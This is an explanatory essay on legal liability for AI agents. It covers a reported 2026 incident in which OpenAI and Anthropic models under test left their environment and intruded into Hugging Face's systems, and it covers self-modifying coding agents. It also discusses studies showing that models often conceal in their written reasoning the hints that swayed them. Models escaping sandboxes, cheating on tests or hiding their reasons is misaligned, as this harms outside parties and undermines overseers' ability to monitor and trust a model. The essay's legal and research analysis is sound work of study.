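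O'Keefe and colleagues propose that courts infer an AI agent's intention and attribute it to the company, and the incidents give some idea of what would happen if they did. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat, which looks like a guilty purpose. But Anthropic had told some of its models that everything around them was a simulation, and a configuration error made this untrue. A person who honestly believed the same would not be guilty of hacking. Anthropic would then escape liability because of its own mistake, even though the intrusion was no different for the companies whose systems its models entered.

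A law aimed at the people who run the test would avoid that result. It could punish staff or companies that test dangerous abilities without adequate barriers, whatever the model was trying to do. Prosecutors already have considerable discretion over whom to charge. Techdirt quotes speculation by the news site TechCrunch that prosecutors might have been keener to bring a case if the models had come from a Chinese company or had attacked critical infrastructure.

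A civil claim under the Act would face the same obstacle because it also requires intentional access, so Hugging Face would have to rely on other law.

### The investigation by the FTC

Under consumer law, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant harm. A practice can be unfair because it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid. This makes the agency the most likely American body to hold the developers to account.

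By the end of September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The inquiry reportedly covers the companies' controls on AI agents, their handling of consumer data and the incidents in which agents left their test environments (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

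Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can also enforce safety commitments such as those the leading developers made at the White House in the same week. A company that promises to contain its models during tests but does not may have deceived its customers, and the FTC would not need to show that anyone intended an intrusion.

The FTC, however, usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to change its conduct, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. Such an order could require safer tests in future but would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face. The agency's interest in METR could also make outside evaluators hesitate to work closely with developers, since a failed test might put the evaluators under investigation too.

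### Strangers and ownerless agents

Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence. It could argue strongly that anyone who tests a model's hacking skills should foresee an escape. But American courts are often reluctant to award damages to a stranger for purely financial losses, and copied data and the cost of an investigation may count as such losses. The claim would be easier if the models had damaged a machine or injured somebody.

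Product liability fits a model under test even less well. It normally applies to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, and OpenAI had not yet released everything it was testing. A customer injured by a finished model therefore has a clearer legal claim than an outsider harmed while the developer is still finding out what the model can do, although the danger to the outsider may be greater. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that important gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers.

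A court could fill part of this gap with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. That rule mainly covers physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to data theft.

Even then, the victim would need someone to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. As Farrar describes it, the scheme considers how dangerous a system is and whether anybody can answer for it:

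| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents without human control |

Owners pay for the harm that both Pomeranians and pit bulls do, but regulators watch pit bulls more closely. The law mostly tolerates foxes, whereas medieval communities hunted wolves down.

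Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but the comparison does not quite fit, because everyone soon knew that the models that had escaped their test were OpenAI's. A closer comparison is a pit bull that has slipped its lead but still has an owner. The question is then whether the owner must pay for the bite without proof of carelessness. Old English law also made the keeper of an animal strictly liable once the keeper knew that it was dangerous. A developer that tests how well a model can hack has at least good reason to suspect that the model might be dangerous.

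Liability rules achieve little when nobody will answer for an agent. The remaining options include a compensation fund, or a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers and switch off such agents. These would work only while the agent needs a computer that somebody else controls.

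## Who answers for a system that has changed since release

The Singapore judges in *Quoine v. B2C2* could ask what the programmer had believed, because his program still worked as he had written it. If a system has changed since its release, the developer can say the system was safe when sold, and the user can say they altered nothing. How often courts will hear these arguments depends on how much AI systems change themselves in practice.

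### How much systems change themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with a single coding agent and repeats four steps:

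1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent processes the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When the researchers let only the original agent make the changes, the gains soon tapered off. A human programmer might have added most of the new features, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The features also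 worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

The system edited its own tools and code, but the weights of its language model never changed. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could not affect other computers, and the researchers did not use the resulting agents for real software work.

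The Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for deciding what to improve was also fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. Their system's score for predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because it learned to answer in the required format. Its score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The system also gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, which helped it on an unrelated task, grading mathematics solutions. The researchers do not claim that such improvement can continue without limit.

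Other successors vary the method. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several versions of an agent before deciding what to change, whereas earlier systems usually learned from one agent's failure on one task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working. This timing matters for the law because a person could step in after the Darwin Gödel Machine finishes a version and before it tests it, but an agent that changes in the middle of a job leaves no such pause.

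AI companies also use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company published the estimate with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes to measure how well people oversee AI agents.

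An outside check of such figures was only partly reassuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Their finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before is also uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up.

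Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. By late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug newer ones, which can happen while humans still take part in most code changes.

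The two companies' percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. But at both companies, people approve most changes and decide whether to release the finished model. For liability, the release decision matters more than how much of the work AI did. A company that sells a new model is responsible for it as its developer, just as a carmaker is responsible for a car that robots welded. The harder cases are systems that keep changing after the sale, when the developer may no longer be monitoring them.

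### A triage tool that gets worse

Medicine has dealt with this problem the longest. Suppose that in January 2027 a developer starts selling a tool that sorts photographs of skin lesions into urgent and routine. Hospitals in the United States and Europe buy it. Every night, each hospital's copy adjusts its weights using the diagnoses the hospital's dermatologists have made since the photographs were sorted.

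At first the tool labels 4 percent of urgent cases as routine in every group of patients. By July, a feedback loop has raised that rate to 11 percent among patients with dark skin in one hospital's copy. Patients labelled routine wait months for an appointment, and the tool counts them as healthy until then. Each missed cancer therefore trains it to classify similar lesions as harmless. The rate rose among patients with dark skin because the first cancers missed in that group happened to look alike.

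The hospital sees 2,000 urgent cases in the next six months, 200 of them in this group. The tool misses 22 of the 200, where it would once have missed 8. One of the 22 patients, whose cancer has spread by the time a dermatologist examines it, wants compensation.

### Permission for changes that have not happened yet

Under American law, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that made such changes every night would need a new application each time. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which authorises a range of future changes together with the device. The maker does not have to apply again for changes that follow the plan.

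The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the developer intends. The second sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and install each new version. The third assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, including how they might interact. A plan can cover automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, but the device must keep its intended use.

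For the triage tool, the plan might permit retraining on a hospital's own photographs if the new version misses less than 5 percent of the urgent cases in a fixed test. The July version would pass, despite the harmful change, because the limit applies only to the average. It misses 11 percent of urgent cases among patients with dark skin and 4 percent among other patients. Patients with dark skin account for one urgent case in ten, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 11, or 4.7 percent.

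A better plan would also set a limit for each group, which requires enough photographs from each. If the test contains 250 urgent cases, only about 25 come from this group. A version that misses 11 percent of urgent cases in the group would still miss no more than one of those 25 more than a fifth of the time, and one miss is what we would expect from the original. The software could therefore pass by chance one night and install the worse version. A developer can correct this by giving small groups a larger share of the test photographs than their share of patients.

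If the tool had changed in ways its plan didn't allow, the developer might have been selling a device without the required permission, and the FDA could seek a recall. But the patient cannot sue under the FDA's statute and has to rely on state law.

FDA approval can even block a patient's claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval by the strictest route bars most state claims that would demand more of a device than the FDA did. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) leaves most such claims open for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble one already on sale. Much triage software takes that easier route, so the patient can probably still sue.

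### Substantial modification in Europe

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, a class that includes many medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must have the system assessed before selling it. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

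The Act permits systems to change after release, but it also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This duty should prevent feedback loops like the triage tool's. Providers must also monitor their systems after the sale, and a hospital that finds a risk to patients must inform the provider and stop using the tool.

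It is harder to say when the tool became a different one. A rise of 7 percentage points over 180 nights is about 0.04 points a night, and no single night's adjustment would look substantial. The July version might well count as a substantial change from the system that the assessors examined in January. But somebody has to keep comparing the current version with the January one, because the differences from one night to the next will always be too small to raise an alarm.

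A hospital can also take over the provider's duties by making a substantial modification itself. If the developer had sold the tool with learning switched off and the hospital's technicians had switched it on against the instructions, the hospital would probably have to answer as the provider. If the hospital only used the learning feature it had bought, the developer would remain the provider.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act they start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. A second proposal, from December 2025, would stop the Act's main requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Fines under the Act go to public authorities, and the Act gives injured patients no claim to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

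### Defects that appear after the sale

European patients will instead rely mainly on the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and it makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they were careful.

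Under the old directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence suits makers of self-modifying machines well. The triage tool's developer could have produced its January test results, which showed an error rate of 4 percent for every group, and blamed the defect on what happened later. The patient could have answered that the tool was defective from the start because it could learn the wrong lesson, but a court might not have agreed.

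The new directive keeps the defence unless the defect results from software, a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises the change or can supply updates. The triage tool's developer authorised the nightly learning and could have sent the hospital a correction, so it can't use the January results as a defence.

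The patient still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning. A preamble to the directive adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. That helps the patient, but does not make every wrong answer a defect. If dermatologists who looked at the same photographs missed 12 percent of urgent cases in this group, the developer could argue that missing 11 percent was safe enough, though the argument would be weaker if its brochure had promised 4 percent.

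The developer might also argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The new directive applies this test to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, not only to the day of the sale. The defence should fail here because an ordinary comparison of error rates by skin colour would have revealed the problem in July.

The preamble also says that a product substantially modified by continuous learning should count as newly put into service at the time of the modification. A claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. It may also bring some older tools under the new rules. However, a developer and a patient would first have to agree on the date when the product became substantially different.

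### Negligence and the other fourteen patients

An American patient who sues for negligence will struggle to show that releasing the tool in January was careless. The better argument is that the developer let it keep learning without checking how it performed on each group of patients, or that the hospital relied on it for six months without comparing its labels with the final diagnoses.

The *Carroll Towing* formula gives a rough answer. Suppose checks by group would cost 20,000 every six months, and the 14 extra late diagnoses cause losses of 50,000 each, or 700,000 in total. If a reasonable developer would have put the chance of such a deterioration at one in 20, the expected harm was 35,000, more than the cost of the checks, so skipping them was careless. At one in 50, the expected harm was 14,000, less than the cost of the checks, so the patient would lose. The European patient could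 still win, because liability there does not depend on the manufacturer's care.

The developer and the hospital will also blame each other. The developer may have written in its manual that the hospital should audit the results every month. The hospital will reply that only the developer could see or reverse the changes to the weights. An American court can find both careless and divide the damages, and jurors may well do so. A claim against the dermatologist is less likely to succeed, because the tool sent the patient to the back of the queue and the dermatologist never saw the photograph.

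Either patient also has to connect the injury to the change. Of the 22 patients whose cancers the tool missed, about 8 would have been missed by the January version too, so the chance that any given one was injured because the tool got worse is about 14 in 22, or 64 percent. That meets the usual American standard, which requires a claimant to show that the change more likely than not caused the injury. If the error rate had risen only to 7 percent, the chance would have been 3 in 7, or about 43 percent, and every patient could have lost even though the change had injured some of them.

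A saved copy of the January version would make this arithmetic unnecessary. An expert could run the patient's photograph through it and see whether it answered "urgent". European law also eases the burden of proof in some technically difficult cases, which will matter most where nobody kept a copy.

Whether the tool stayed within its approved plan affects each body of law differently:

| | The tool stayed within the plan | The tool left the plan | What the patient can recover |
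|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules | No new application | The developer may need new permission; the FDA can seek a recall | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | No new assessment, but monitoring continues | A new assessment if the change is substantial | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Evidence that the tool was safe, but no complete defence | Breach of a legal safety requirement can itself make the tool defective | Full damages from the developer, without proof of carelessness |
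| American negligence law | Evidence of care, usually not conclusive | Often strong evidence of carelessness | Damages from whoever was careless |

### Agents whose changes nobody can list

The triage tool has a single purpose, and its developer knows roughly how it will change. Neither is true of a general-purpose agent. No plan for the bicycle shops' purchasing agent would have mentioned that it might learn to describe lithium batteries as "bicycle parts". In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the system added a lasting memory that nobody had specifically asked for, so a plan that covered only edits to its tools would soon have been out of date.

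A regulator could instead list what must not change. *Hyperagents* did this in its main experiments, where the system could edit nearly all of its own program but not the tests that scored it or the rule for choosing parents. A plan for the purchasing agent could fix its spending limit, its log and the script that requests a person's approval, preferably on a computer that the agent cannot reach. Such a plan is short enough to write, and an inspector can check it. It would not have saved the van driver, though, because the false declarations did not involve changing any of those parts.

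The plan could also require tests before each new version starts work. For skin lesions, a developer can assemble photographs with known diagnoses. For an agent that buys, writes, books and negotiates, no set of tests covers more than a small part of the job. Zhang and colleagues warned that self-improvement could amplify any fault that the tests do not measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents on the way to its best agent, so a rule that no change may reduce performance would have stopped it there. A regulator could reasonably allow bad intermediate versions inside a sandbox and assess only the one that a company wants to release. For an agent that rewrites its tools in the middle of a job, the only real choice is to restrict what those tools can access.

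The AI Act also fits such agents poorly because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent may have no purpose more specific than helping its user. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside these agents. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Darwin Gödel Machine would not count as having modified its model under this test, although its SWE-bench score more than doubled.

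The Product Liability Directive handles change much better because nobody has to predict it. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, or can update it, a court can hold the developer to the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, whatever the agent has learned. The main limits are that only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use for work. The van driver could claim for the burns, but not for a van used only for business. A firm like PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database.

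Negligence law can also adapt, because a court can examine the decision to let an agent modify itself rather than each modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers gave an example of reasonable care when they used a sandbox, set time limits, monitored the changes and archived every version so that they could restore earlier ones. No custom yet obliges companies to do the same. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most of the industry lacked them too. A developer who kept no earlier version of a self-modifying agent would be in a similar position, since storage is cheap and the precaution is well known.

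The developer's responsibility is weakest for agents that people download and run themselves. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside any business. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. But if a shop owner downloads an agent released this way, lets it rewrite itself for a year, and it then injures someone, the injured person has no manufacturer to claim from and must prove that the shop owner was careless.

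## Whether a machine's decision can be traced well enough to judge it

People injured by a machine, such as the driver burned by the bicycle shops' undeclared battery, often have to prove something about a decision that nobody observed. To judge the purchasing agent's false description of the parcel, a court might want to know what the agent did, what caused it to do so, what reasons it had, and which human choice led to it.

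| What a court may want to know | Possible answer for the battery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | It booked the parcel as "bicycle parts" | The activity log |
| What caused this | A note in its memory that such parcels cost less | Reruns without the note, in which the agent declares the battery |
| What reasons it had | To save 40, or because it took the battery for an ordinary part | Its written reasoning, if that is accurate |
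| Which human choice lay behind it | An order to cut shipping costs by 10 percent, with no check on declarations | Emails, instructions, design documents, witnesses |

A good log shows what the agent did, and someone suing a strictly liable operator needs little more. A prosecutor alleging fraud would also need to show why the agent did it. The note caused the false description whether the agent was hiding the battery or had misclassified it, but a clerk would be dishonest in the first case and only careless in the second.

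### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Desai and Riedl warn courts against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of how it made a decision. In their example, a user tells an AI agent to get an urgent document to an office by nine the next morning, and the agent spends $150 on a courier. The agent can explain that the request sounded urgent and set no price limit. This explanation helps the user write a better instruction next time, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the software made the choice, so Desai and Riedl doubt that it should establish liability.

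Researchers test such explanations by planting a hint and checking whether the model admits to using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 openly available models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without any hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
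4. Another model reads the written reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Young adapted the design from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 percent of such hints and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent.

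The higher figures do not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both experiments and scored 74.8 percent in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. When Young used a different method to classify the same answers, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A lawyer who cited one of these overall rates in court could expect opposing counsel to cite the other.

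How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4 percent of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of hints that said the model had chosen the same answer before. Their reasoning was therefore more likely to reveal obvious rule-breaking than an ordinary bias, though it still left out about a fifth of the rule-breaking.

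Users usually see less than the full reasoning text. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, finds that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4 percent of the cases where the hint influenced the model. An injured person should therefore ask for the reasoning text as well as the messages the user received.

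Training may make a model's written reasoning more faithful. *CASE* (2026) describes a method that strengthens the influence of the written reasoning on the answer and weakens the direct influence of the instruction. On average, the method made reasoning over 37 percent more faithful than the best earlier methods did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves already help others predict what the models will do. With the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

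But those models were classifying cases from tables of data, as *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out. When Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, the explanations did not help anyone predict that behaviour. A model's account of why it rejected a loan application may therefore deserve more trust than a purchasing agent's account of why it described a battery as a part.

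### Finding a cause by experiment

Karvonen and colleagues look for the causes of a model's behaviour without relying on the model's own explanation. An AI investigator changes one thing in the prompt, runs the model again many times and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

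Lawyers ask much the same question when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Suppose an expert reruns the purchasing agent 30 times with the saved note and 30 times without it, and the agent misdescribes the battery in 27 of the runs with the note and 2 of the runs without it. About 2 of the 27 false descriptions would have happened without the note, so the chance that the note caused the one that led to the driver's burns is about 25 in 27, or 93 percent. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' method costs only one or two dollars, but an expert witness's fee would be higher.

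The expert needs the version of the agent that made the booking, with its memory as it stood that day. One rerun isn't enough, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Its explanations can vary too, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes.

If no experiment is possible, an expert might try to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this, and none improved an AI system's predictions of whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One of the tools, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into English descriptions. Its descriptions almost always mentioned both the real cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 percent of cases. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), such descriptions also contain false claims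 about what the model has just read, and further training does not make these claims rarer. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a similar objection.

The same kinds of tool have worked better on models that researchers had trained to hide something. They might help a shop that suspects a developer of secretly training its agent to favour one supplier, but they would help the driver less, because nobody planned the accident. Other researchers are working on methods better suited to finding causes. *ADAG* (2026) automatically traces groups of artificial neurons that affect a model's output, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes building models that show how much each part of the input contributed. A court cannot order such a design after an accident, but a regulator could require it beforehand.

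### The people behind the decision

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose examining a machine's behaviour mainly as evidence about people. They treat the goals a system pursues as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as one for foresight, and its safety features as a sign of how much care went into it. A court would then draw a graph of how the developer, the user and the AI agents influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame.

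The safety features are the most useful of these, because people decided on them and usually left records. Whether the purchasing agent "intended" to hide the battery is debatable, but the developer's emails may show that a manager rejected an engineer's proposal for a check on declarations, and the manager can be questioned under oath.

A court that doesn't trace how a machine reached its decision may blame the person closest to the machine. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang recount that prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and charged the safety driver instead.

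### How courts decide without knowing everything

Courts have long judged people without finding out what they were thinking. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer stacked his hay near a neighbour's cottages, and it caught fire and burned them down. He argued that he had used his best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person. A court can likewise compare the agent's parcel description with what a competent clerk would have written, as Ayres and Balkin propose.

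The court still needs facts, and the developer has most of them. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses this imbalance in two articles.

Under Article 9 of *Directive 2024/2853*, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the preamble, a manufacturer may also have to create new documents by compiling the data it has. So a developer that had never calculated its system's error rate for each group of patients could have to do so for the court.

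Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but then lists shortcuts. The court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which includes lacking a legally required means of keeping logs, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

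Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If a case remains too difficult to prove despite disclosure, particularly for technical reasons, the claimant has to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. According to the preamble, the claimant need not explain how the AI system works, or even why that makes the case difficult. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

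### What a person scored by a machine must be told

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation even if they are not suing anyone for damages. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

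An Austrian court held that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, thought the company had met its obligation. A second court asked an expert what the customer should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the result.

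In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not simply give her a formula or a detailed description of every step, because few people could understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if she had scored 480 and needed 500, the company could tell her that two more years at the same address would have raised her score sufficiently.

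Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrecy, which normally defeated such requests under an Austrian statute. The Court rejected that blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The suggested explanation amounts to the experiment Karvonen and colleagues run, in which someone changes one input and sees whether the result changes. This test is easy with a fixed scoring formula, but a language model requires many runs, and a system that has changed since the decision requires a saved copy of the earlier version. The test also doesn't show that the criterion was fair, since an address, for example, can reveal a good deal about someone's ethnic origin. The right itself covers only decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious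 effects on a person.

### One patient's proof

The skin cancer patient, one of 22 people with dark skin whom the triage tool wrongly labelled routine, could use both sets of rules.

| Stage | Without these rules | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what happened | The patient knows only the label and the date of the diagnosis | The hospital explains which differences in the data would have changed the label |
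| Getting the developer's records | National procedure decides, and some countries rarely make a party hand over internal files | The court orders disclosure once the claim is plausible |
| Proving the defect | The patient needs an expert and enough data | The court presumes it if the developer withholds evidence or broke a relevant safety rule |
| Proving the cause | A 64 percent chance may be too low | The court presumes it if late diagnosis is typical of the defect |

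The patient would start with the hospital. Because no dermatologist saw the photograph, the label probably counts as an automated decision. If the hospital had to admit that the same lesion on lighter skin would have been labelled urgent, the claim against the developer would become plausible, and the court could order the developer to produce its error rates for each group.

The causal presumption makes the largest difference. A 64 percent chance that the tool's deterioration caused the injury would satisfy an American court, but according to the directive's preamble, national law in Europe often requires a high degree of probability. With the presumption, the patient no longer has to meet that standard, because a late diagnosis is what one would expect from a tool that misses cancers.

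All 22 patients could rely on the same presumption, so the developer might pay for 22 late diagnoses although its tool's deterioration caused only about 14. The developer could use a saved copy of the January version to show which cancers that version would also have missed, so the rule gives developers a reason to keep old versions. But Article 9 covers only evidence that the developer has, so a developer that keeps nothing has little to disclose. Unless some other law required it to keep records, the patient would have to use the fallback and show that a defect was likely.

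The patient loses these advantages if they sue the hospital for negligence, because the directive covers only claims for defective products. The AI liability directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025 would have applied similar rules on disclosure and causation to fault-based claims. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October 2026, the Parliament's centrist parties disagreed over whether to revive such rules.

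### Whether human minds are any easier to read

Those who think existing law can cope point out that people are opaque too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. Similarly, the model that chose the first show on a list said it did so because the show was famous. Courts have never been able to inspect a defendant's brain, and they convict people of fraud by inferring intent from the defendant's actions.

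The reply is that judges can infer motives from conduct because they and defendants are alike. A judge who hears that a clerk hid a battery to avoid a surcharge understands the motive at once. The same act by an AI agent might come from its cost target, a confusion about categories, or an accident of training that has no human equivalent.

A clerk can also be cross-examined and has reason to fear a perjury charge. Anyone can question a model at length, but it may have no special knowledge of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour, and each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. Nisbett and Wilson suspected something similar of people, whose explanations of their own behaviour often matched what an outsider would have guessed.

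The strongest part of the reply is that an agent may change before the trial. The clerk who filled in the form in March is still roughly the same person when the trial begins, but an agent that has since rewritten its tools or adjusted its weights may no longer make the same decision. Testing the current version could therefore wrongly clear or condemn the system. If somebody saved the March version, however, it can provide better evidence than the clerk, because an expert can rerun the decision many times and change one fact at a time, which no court can do with a person.

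The comparison with human opacity is convincing for claims that depend on conduct, such as negligence, defective products, most breaches of contract, and vicarious liability with an objective standard. The driver can win without explaining why the agent misdescribed the battery. The same is true of discrimination claims based on unequal results, for which a court compares rejection rates.

The reply matters more for claims that depend on a reason, such as fraud, deliberate discrimination, hacking with intent, and disloyalty to a principal. If an agent buys from the more expensive of two suppliers, it may have judged that supplier's goods to be better, or it may be favouring a supplier that pays its developer a commission. The order looks the same either way. With a saved copy of the agent, the shops could offer it 200 pairs of identical bids and randomly assign the suppliers' names. If it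 chose the commission-paying supplier 150 times instead of about 100, they would have good evidence of favouritism, though not proof of why it placed any particular order.

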